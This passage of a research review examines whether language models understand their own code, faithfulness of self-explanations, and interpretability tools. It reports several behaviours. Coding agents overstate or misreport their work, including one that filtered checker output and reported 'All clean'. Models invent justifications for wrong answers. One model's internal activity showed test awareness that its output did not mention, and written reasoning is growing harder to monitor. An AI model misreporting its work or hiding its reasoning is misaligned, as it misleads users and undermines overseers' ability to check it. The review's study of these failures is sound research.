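| Variable declaration | 60 | 63% | 93% |
| Variable role | 47 | 83% | 91% |
| Line purpose | 16 | 88% | 100% |
| Loop count | 50 | 68% | 86% |
| Variable trace | 56 | 55% | 70% |
| All | 399 | 69% | 88% |

GPT-3.5 wrote all the programs, so only its score of 69% shows how well a model answered questions about its own code. GPT-4 did better on every type of question even though it was reading another model's code, so being the stronger model helped more than being the author. Both models also did better on the two types of tracing question than students in earlier studies, who got 30% to 50% of comparable questions right.

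Results varied a lot between exercises. On variable traces for programs that add up the odd numbers among three integers, GPT-4 got 20% right and GPT-3.5 got 80%. For an exercise about the longest run of consecutive integers, GPT-4 got 60% and GPT-3.5 got 10%. Each figure comes from at most ten questions, so much of the variation could be chance.

### Which mistakes show poor comprehension

The researchers classified each wrong answer by the first mistake in its explanation. In a practice round, two of them agreed only moderately (0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the counts are approximate. The table merges a few of their categories and covers all but one of each model's wrong answers:

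| Mistake | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Described the program's execution wrongly | 31 | 10 |
| Didn't analyse the code in enough detail | 9 | 2 |
| Mistook one element of the code for another | 6 | 0 |
| Counted lines wrongly | 30 | 13 |
| Answered a slightly different question | 12 | 6 |
| Explained correctly but chose a wrong option | 17 | 1 |
| Gave no explanation, or an answer that wasn't an option | 13 | 0 |
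| Chose a wrong option, then invented a justification | 3 | 14 |

The first three rows show the clearest failures of comprehension. For example, GPT-3.5 used `sum`, Python's built-in function for adding up a list, in one program but then called it a variable.

About a quarter of each model's mistakes came from miscounting lines. The models often began counting after the line that defines the function, and sometimes counted inconsistently within one answer. Students usually see line numbers in an editor, so these mistakes are weak evidence about whether a model knows where a loop ends. If all the miscounted answers had been right, GPT-3.5 would have scored 77% and GPT-4 91%. Testers can avoid the problem by numbering the lines in the prompt or asking the model to quote the line.

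GPT-4's most common mistake was to choose a wrong option and then make something up to justify it. One program had a loop that ended on line 7. GPT-4 answered line 6, correctly explained that line 7 was inside the loop, and then concluded that the loop ended on line 6.

Ten of the 14 cases were variable traces, where answering first means giving the whole sequence of values before working through any of it. The prompt told the models to answer and explain, and GPT-4 nearly always did so in that order. The researchers think the model then stuck to its answer because it continues from the text it has already written. In a small informal trial, asking the model to explain each option before choosing seemed to help.

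Many of the 14 errors may have occurred because GPT-4 answered before working through the code, not because it was unable to trace the code more carefully. Its justifications were still inaccurate, whatever led it to those answers. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, so they should be less prone to such errors.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with models from 2026. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues asked similar questions about the purpose of functions, the roles of their variables and unusual inputs, but they used existing code rather than code the models had written. Current reasoning models make few mistakes when tracing programs as short as those in the original experiment, so they would probably get nearly all of its questions right. A more useful repeat would ask coding agents about the long programs they build over many sessions.

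### What a model wrote and what it meant to write

All 60 programs solved their exercises correctly. This makes some questions easier, because a model can often predict what a correct program does from what it is meant to do.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Code?*, Liu, Ibrahimzada and colleagues (2024) had nine models predict the outputs of programs the models had written. The researchers again used only programs that passed their tests. GPT-4 solved 87% of the MBPP problems, but correctly predicted the output for only 83% of those solutions.

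On average, the models did 7.5 percentage points better on their own solutions than on programs in general. Much of this advantage came from the choice of problems, since a model's own correct solutions are all to problems it can solve. The advantage over reference solutions to problems the models had solved was 1.5 points. For programs the models had translated between Java and Python, the advantage fell from 10.3 points to 6.3. The models' advantage on code from their own family in CoRE was also small.

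Incorrect programs are a better test, because their actual output differs from the intended output. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected programs that were wrong but good enough to pass a weak check. When asked whether a program was correct, CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time and GPT-4 about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the first three models traced a wrong program, they frequently gave the output of a correct one, even though the prompt didn't include the problem the program was meant to solve.

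The models were no worse at judging or tracing their own wrong programs than those written by other models. CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder also tried to repair their own programs after being told only that something was wrong. In most settings they succeeded less often than if they had started again from scratch. This fits the idea that they didn't understand what they had written, though repairing a program is also harder than describing its fault.

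### Comparing a model's explanation, code and tests

A model that understands its solution to a problem should be able to explain it, implement it and choose inputs that would expose mistakes. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, tested all three abilities on 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site. The models included DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. For each problem, a model produced:

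- **an editorial**, which explains in words how to solve the problem, without giving the code. Another model, o3-mini, scored it against the official editorial;
- **a program in C++**, which had to pass all the official tests;
- **a set of test inputs**, which had to expose every incorrect human submission. The official solution supplied the correct outputs.

Editorial scores were typically 0 to 20 percentage points higher than code scores, with the widest gaps on problems of medium difficulty. Test input scores, by contrast, were lowest on medium problems, which have many special cases, and rose again on the hardest ones, where the main difficulty is finding the right algorithm. Giving a model the official editorial improved its code but hardly changed the quality of its test inputs.

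The gap between editorials and code is weaker evidence than it seems that a model is explaining something it doesn't understand. An editorial describes how to approach the problem, whereas the questions about learners' code are about a finished program. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because o3-mini may have given partial credit for an incomplete editorial, while a program failed if it missed a single test.

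**Using its own explanation.** Zhang and colleagues found that models wrote little better code when they first received their own editorial. Official editorials helped much more. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, found much the same with 19 models and 83 contest problems. The table shows the share of problems that some of them solved on the first try:

| Model | No editorial | Own editorial | Expert's editorial |
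|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

Writing an editorial first changed the number of problems GPT-5 solved by one. This isn't surprising, since the editorial contained only what GPT-5 could already work out. A wrong editorial can also commit the model to a bad plan, which may be why GPT-OSS-120B did worse. DeepSeek-R1 is a clear exception, and did slightly better with its own editorials than with the expert's.

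GPT-5 failed 14 of the 83 problems even when given a correct explanation. Those failures must have come from turning the explanation into code, or from details that the expert had left out. Smaller models have more trouble with this step. In *Decalage* (2026), when a small model's reasoning mentioned a check, the function it wrote contained one only 33.5% of the time, compared with 12.9% when the reasoning didn't mention one. The researchers looked for checks by searching the code for certain text patterns, so they may have missed some.

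**Passing its own tests.** In *Coding Triangle*, model-written programs passed the models' own tests more often than the official tests. The pass rate was up to 5 points higher when the model chose the inputs and the official solution supplied the outputs, and up to 40 points higher when the model also wrote the expected outputs.

The larger gap suggests that a model's program and its expected outputs often contain the same mistake, much as two errors can cancel out in a round-trip test. Part of the gap may also arise because a model that has to work out the outputs itself will probably choose simpler inputs. Either way, agreement between a model's code and its tests is weak evidence that the code or the tests are correct.

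**Judging its own solutions.** DeepSeek-V3 also had to say whether solutions were correct. Its accuracy on human solutions fell as the problems got harder, but its accuracy on its own solutions rose again on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can recognise its own mistakes. But the models failed most of the hardest problems, so DeepSeek-V3 could have scored well on them by rejecting any solution to a problem that looked hard. A fairer test would use equal numbers of right and wrong solutions at each level of difficulty.

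### What "its own code" means for a model

A student answering questions about a program they wrote last week can reread it and can also remember things that aren't in the code, such as what they tried first and what went wrong. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, five participants said that the mistakes they had made while programming helped them find the planted errors later. Participants also raised fewer false alarms in code they had written alone, where 3 of the 127 places they marked were not errors, compared with 17 of 134 in code they had never seen.

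A model shown its own program in a new session has only the program's text to work from, unless someone also supplies notes or a log. GPT-3.5 was in this position in the 2024 experiment because the researchers pasted each program into the prompt. Within a single conversation, a model can also look back at the request, its earlier attempts and any reasoning that remains visible. This is closer to remembering, but the model is still rereading text.

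*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to make a scheduling program accept Sunday as the last day in a range of weekdays. The agent succeeded when it started from code the developers had written. When it started from its own earlier code, which had passed the tests at the time, 8 of the 10 new tests failed because that code left some names undefined. A programmer who remembered taking a shortcut in the earlier code might have known to check it. The researchers chose this as one of two examples, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

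**Recognising its own style.** A model might still have some of an author's advantage if it could recognise its own code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five models single solutions to programming problems and asked whether they had written them. One third were the model's own. Always answering "no" would therefore score 67%, so the researchers used balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ × [ P(yes | own code) + P(no | another model's code) ]

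A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% by this measure. The models tested scored between 49% and 58%. GPT-5 never answered "yes" for any of the 1,668 programs, and sometimes replied that it couldn't know.

When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, some appeared to do much better. GPT-5 chose correctly 82% of the time when its program was paired with one by Grok 4 Fast, but always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which writes short programs, chose its own only about 30% of the time. Most of the models seemed to pick the longer, better-documented program as their own.

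Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, documentation and type labels, and renamed local variables. GPT-5's score against Grok fell to 45%. A simple classifier trained on short sequences of characters still identified the author in 94% of those pairs, so the code contained signs of its author that GPT-5 didn't use.

These results may not hold for every model, since GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 21 models on code and other text, and also found that models tend to identify the text they rate higher as their own. But most models did somewhat better than chance at telling their own text from that of similarly strong models, and training improved recognition further. Recognition was typically worse when the text was presented as the model's own earlier replies.

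**What authorship contributes.** Two comparisons would separate familiarity with a style from access to the original conversation:

familiarity = P(correct | own code, new session) − P(correct | another author's code, new session)

access = P(correct | own code, same session) − P(correct | own code, new session)

Tests of familiarity and tests of access should use the same kinds of question, and tests of familiarity should also compare programs for the same problems. Liu and colleagues found a difference of 1.5 points, which is a rough estimate of the effect of familiarity for older models. There seem to be no good estimates of the effect of access, although it is closer to what a student gains from remembering.

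The tester should also use the same wording about authorship throughout. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier output more favourably than identical output attributed to another model. A model might therefore be less likely to acknowledge a bug in a program attributed to it.

Asking a model whether it wrote a program is a poor substitute for these comparisons. A model may say "yes" only because the program looks good, and GPT-5's reply that it couldn't know is reasonable for a model that has only the text. Even perfect recognition wouldn't show that a model understands the code. The classifier usually identified the author correctly but couldn't have answered any questions about what the programs do.

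## Whether a self-explanation describes how the answer was reached

When GPT-4 picked a wrong option and then made up a reason for it, the reason was false of the program and probably false of how GPT-4 had chosen. A self-explanation can also fail in only one of these ways. Suppose the example function is called `longest_positive_run`, which gives away its purpose, and a tester asks what it returns for the list 3, 1, -2, 4, 5, 6, 0, 7. A model could answer 3 in any of these four cases:

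| | Accurate explanation | Inaccurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model traces the loop correctly and reports that trace | The model traces the loop in the mistaken belief that `best` changes only when a run ends, and reports that trace |
| Unfaithful | The model guesses 3 from the name and a glance at the list, then writes a correct textbook trace as its reasoning | The model guesses 3 in the same way, then writes the mistaken trace as its reasoning |

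A correct trace that the model writes after guessing the answer is the hardest of these to catch, because every line is true of the program. But it would lead a user to think the model had read the function carefully and to expect the same care with other functions, including ones with misleading names.

### What tracing and editing can't settle

Tracing and editing tasks directly test whether a model's account of a program is accurate. They reveal little about how the model reached an earlier answer, because it works out each new answer from scratch (see the section on tracing).

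A model that guessed from the name may not read the code properly until someone asks for an edit. Treating success on these tasks as evidence that the explanation was faithful assumes that the model works the same way each time, and that a model working some other way would have failed.

For the same reason, the wrong intermediate states, the flawed reasoning behind correct predictions and GPT-4's invented justifications are mainly evidence that explanations can be inaccurate.

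When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, testers can also alter that reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as Lanham and others did in 2023. For the example function, a tester could change the reasoning so that `cur` reaches 4 after the 6, then let the model continue. If the model answers 4, it was relying on the written reasoning. If it still answers 3, it may have ignored the reasoning or corrected the mistake.

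### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a more general test. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. The test works as follows:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester chooses a related question that differs in one or two details.
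3. An observer, which is another language model, sees the original question, the model's answer and the related question. It predicts how the model will answer the related question.
4. The observer makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model answers the related question, and the tester checks both predictions.

The observer has to predict what the model will answer, even if that answer is wrong. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, the normalized simulatability gain is

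NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%, because they removed a third of its mistakes. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the observer.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. None of the questions involved code. Six sets of questions described a person and asked a yes-or-no question about them, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Each set had 1,000 pairs of questions, and five observer models made the predictions. The researchers took the related questions from existing data because editing questions can produce impossible cases, such as a patient whose medical details contradict each other.

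Explanations from every model raised the observers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for a gain of 11% to 37%. The average gain across models ranged from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Very small models gave less useful explanations, but usefulness showed no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 8% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a vehicle continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so the victims' sex seems to have mattered more than the stated principle.

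Random variation explains some of the failed predictions. A model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly, however good its explanations are. The researchers estimated that perfect predictions would have produced a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 36% and 35%, so most of the shortfall must come from incomplete or false explanations, or from observers that used them poorly.

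### Whether models know something special about themselves

An explanation might help an observer simply because any sensible explanation would. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family:

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
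|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The advantage is consistent but small compared with the total gain, most of which came from reasons that another model could supply without access to the process behind the answer.

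A model could have this small advantage without observing its own workings. The tendencies that made it weigh age heavily in a diagnosis may also make it mention age when it later writes a plausible reason. Its explanation would then fit its behaviour better than an outsider's would, without being a report of how it reached the diagnosis.

Research on introspection hasn't settled the matter. In a common experiment, researchers add the internal activity associated with a concept to a model and ask whether it notices anything. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of such work and repeated experiments on many models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection, although the most promising models are hard to test outside the companies that built them.

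### Applying the test to code

The same method could test explanations of programs. Suppose a model says that the example function returns 2 for the list 2, 5, -1, 4. The list contains no zeros, so the answer alone doesn't reveal how the model treats them. The tester then asks an observer what the model will answer for 2, 5, 0, 4:

| Explanation's claim about zero | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| It breaks a run | 2 |
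| It counts as a positive number | 4 |
| The function skips it and the run continues | 3 |

The function returns 2 for the new list. If the model explains that zero breaks a run but answers 4, its explanation is accurate about the code but doesn't describe how it handled this list. If it explains that zero counts as positive and answers 4, the explanation is wrong about the code but probably describes how the model reached its answer. A tester would need many such lists, since one mismatch could be a slip.

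Code creates a difficulty that the medical questions didn't. If the observer can see the program, it can work out the correct output and predict that the model will give it. For a model that is right 99% of the time, that prediction is also right 99% of the time, so an explanation can add almost nothing. Hiding the program leaves more room for improvement, but then the test mostly measures accuracy, as a round trip does, and the textbook trace written after a guess would score very well.

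The tester therefore needs questions on which the explained process and the suspected shortcut lead to different answers. One way to create them is to rename the function `count_positives`, as in the section on altered versions. A model that relied on the name will switch its answer from 3 to 6. For strong models, the programs must also be hard enough to produce a reasonable number of mistakes.

### Explanations that leave out an influence

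Changing the name is a version of an older test in which researchers plant something that affects a model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

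The result of such a test is

P(explanation mentions the influence | the influence changed the answer)

Disclosure becomes hard to measure when the influence rarely changes a model's answers. If a planted hint changes only 1% of answers, 1,000 questions yield about ten explanations to check. Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, in which the company said it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A low rate of influenced answers suggests that a model is robust, but it doesn't show that the model would disclose an influence that did change its answer.

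Some features of code may still sway a model's answer, such as the misleading names in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. But the researchers used old models and didn't measure whether the explanations mentioned the names. Most published tests of faithfulness use classification questions, and few, if any, seem to use code.

### The case against trusting self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that self-explanations are very convincing but "questionably faithful". Their opinion paper gives three reasons:

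- A model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, without access to the process that produced its answer.
- Asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the explanation isn't a separate account of a decision that the model would have made anyway.
- Models tend to flatter users and make things up, so they can produce coherent reasons for wrong answers.

The results from Mayne and colleagues only partly answer the first reason. They show that explanations contain useful information about a model's behaviour, whether or not the model has any access to its own workings. But users who want to know what happened inside the model need more than better predictions of its behaviour.

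The second reason is weaker when the model reasons before it answers, because that reasoning is supposed to affect the answer. Mayne and colleagues got similar results when they gave the observers this written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users. The third reason is sound, and the highly misleading explanations are examples of it. It justifies measuring how often such failures happen, but not assuming that every explanation is unfaithful.

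Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticise tests that change a model's input and check how its answer changes. Models' answers vary between runs and in response to trivial edits, such as a missing comma. Models may also keep giving the same answer after a tester removes the relevant words, because they use general knowledge instead.

These problems are serious for tests that delete words, but less serious for the prediction test. Its related questions are complete and realistic, and the observer faces the same unpredictable model with and without the explanation. The critics set this kind of test aside in a footnote because they regard it as derived from faithfulness and plausibility. Code also makes changes easier to control, since the tester can run the program to see whether the correct answer has changed.

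The critics suggest that people treat self-explanations as arguments to check instead of relying on their faithfulness. This is sensible advice for code, because a programmer can often check a claim without knowing how the model reached it. If a model's explanation includes the claim that zero breaks a run, the programmer can read the `else` branch or run a test. Faithfulness matters more when the programmer is deciding whether to trust the model on later programs that nobody will check.

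Training may also help. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on explanations that a separate method built from the words that most affected the models' answers. This made self-explanations more faithful, including on classification tasks outside the training data. The explanations were very simple, mostly single words, so it is unclear whether the same training would work for explaining what a loop does.

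### What coding agents report about their work

Coding agents give another kind of account when they finish a task. They report what they changed, what they tested and whether the result works. Unlike reasoning, much of this leaves a record, because the agent's software logs each edit and command. Suppose an agent has added the starting position to the example function:

| The agent's claim | What happened | Type of failure |
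|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests and they pass." | It never ran them | False report |
| "The function now handles ties correctly." | The tests passed but included no ties, and the code gets ties wrong | Honest error |
| "I used `>` so that the first run would win a tie." | It copied a common pattern, and the tie rule played no part | Unfaithful reasoning |

The log can reveal the false report and a further test can reveal the honest error, but neither can show whether the tie rule affected the agent's choice.

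Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports with the agents' records. The reports came from real sessions that developers had agreed to share. In 162 of them, or 37%, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. The researchers call these claims unfaithful, but they misdescribe what the agent did, not necessarily how it reasoned. The share of individual claims with a problem was lower, at about a fifth, judging from the published scores for the researchers' automatic detector.

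The researchers also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fit more than one category:

| Problem | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated what the work achieved | 69% |
| Misreported an action, a number or the result of a check | 13% |
| Gave an unsupported cause or an incorrect technical rule | 12% |
| Credited work or evidence to the wrong file, version or source | 8% |

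Only the misreported observations clearly resemble false reports. In one, an agent added four files to a list of six and reported a total of 14. In another, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line that showed only that the check had run, then reported "All clean."

Many of the overstatements look more like failures to understand code. One agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page always requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect. Another agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create database tables, and reported that the tables would now exist. The routine threw away every command because each one began with a comment. Tracing either program would have revealed the problem. About 21% of the claims described behaviour under a condition that the code didn't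 handle, so they were wrong predictions about the program.

These shares depend on what users noticed and agents admitted, so less visible problems are probably underrepresented. The 37% figure doesn't have that bias, because the researchers sampled those reports separately. But it comes from public projects whose developers opted in to logging, and it includes minor mistakes as well as serious ones.

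**Whether false reports are becoming more common.** The challenged claims came from a larger collection. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for cases where developers objected to something an agent had done. Inaccurate reports about the agent's own work appeared in 23% of these cases. Their share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of objections fell. Agents may therefore have misreported their work no more often than before, while making fewer other mistakes.

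Outright false reports about testing appear much rarer in controlled experiments. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the researcher could check. The study confirmed 13 exaggerated reports across several hundred steps. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small projects with a tempting shortcut that only made the work look finished. Most of the 14 setups never both took the shortcut and reported success in 12 runs.

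*AgentSWE* (2026), which asks agents to build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted. All nine claimed the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted a failure or unfinished work. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in two test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

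Agents can make honest errors even after careful work. In one part of the benchmark in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents had run tests and seen them pass for 59% of the requests they got wrong. They had some reason to be confident, but their tests didn't cover the fault.

The low rates in these experiments are compatible with the 37%. The experiments mostly counted agents that skipped the work or claimed success when the code plainly failed, whereas Yang, He and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence. Agents seem to rarely invent test runs but often infer too much from the tests they do run.

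Checking a report against the log can also be automated fairly well. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a report and its log and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of the ones human annotators had marked. A detector that also used GPT-6 Astra, but checked for known types of problem, found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers warn that their annotations and the detector may share some errors, so the true figures may be lower.

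### Looking for program state inside a model

Logs record an agent's actions but not how it reached its conclusions. To study how it reached them, researchers can examine a model's internal activity while it works. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Jin and Rinard trained a small model on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text included the start and end of each run, but not the robot's positions in between.

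The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the model's internal activity, to recover those positions. The probe became more accurate as the model's training progressed. The probe itself, rather than the model, might have learned to interpret the programs, so the researchers also trained probes to recover the positions that would result if the commands had different meanings. These probes were less accurate, which suggests that the model had encoded the original meanings.

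This was good evidence that a model trained only to predict text can represent what a program does as it runs. It doesn't show that a large modern model does the same for ordinary Python, or uses that information when it answers. A classifier could read the right running time from Ananthula and Kumarappan's small models, but the models wrote explanations of a different program.

A test of faithfulness would have to show that the model's internal state affects its answer. While the model works on the eight-number list, a researcher could look for the value of `cur` after each number, change that value inside the model and see whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, that would directly support the model's later claim to have traced `cur`. If the researcher can't find the value, the model might have used a shortcut, or the search method might have missed it.

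Tools for checking this are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a method that reads concepts from a model's middle layers. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate values used in reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did. They present this as an early result, and it isn't specific to code.

### Translating internal activity into words

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that limit in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. One copy of the model describes a piece of activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close to the original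 as possible.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, but its written output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. A similar tool might show whether a model was following a loop or responding to a function's name.

The method turns internal activity into words and back, as a round-trip test does with a program, and it has a similar weakness. The training rewards descriptions that help the second copy reconstruct the activity, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly encourages faithfulness, though they found that descriptions became more informative as training continued. These descriptions therefore need checking as much as self-explanations do.

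*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) proposes an alternative that is easier to check. A second model takes a pattern of the original model's internal activity and writes text meant to reproduce it. Researchers can then run the original model on that text and measure how closely its activity matches the pattern. But the text is an example of what triggers the pattern, so someone still has to work out what the pattern means.

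Such tools may become more important because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can trace a short function internally, the trace it writes for the user may have played no part in its answer.

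Lindsey argues that because written reasoning now reveals less, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has put less emphasis on fully explaining how models work and more on research likely to help with safety within 18 months.
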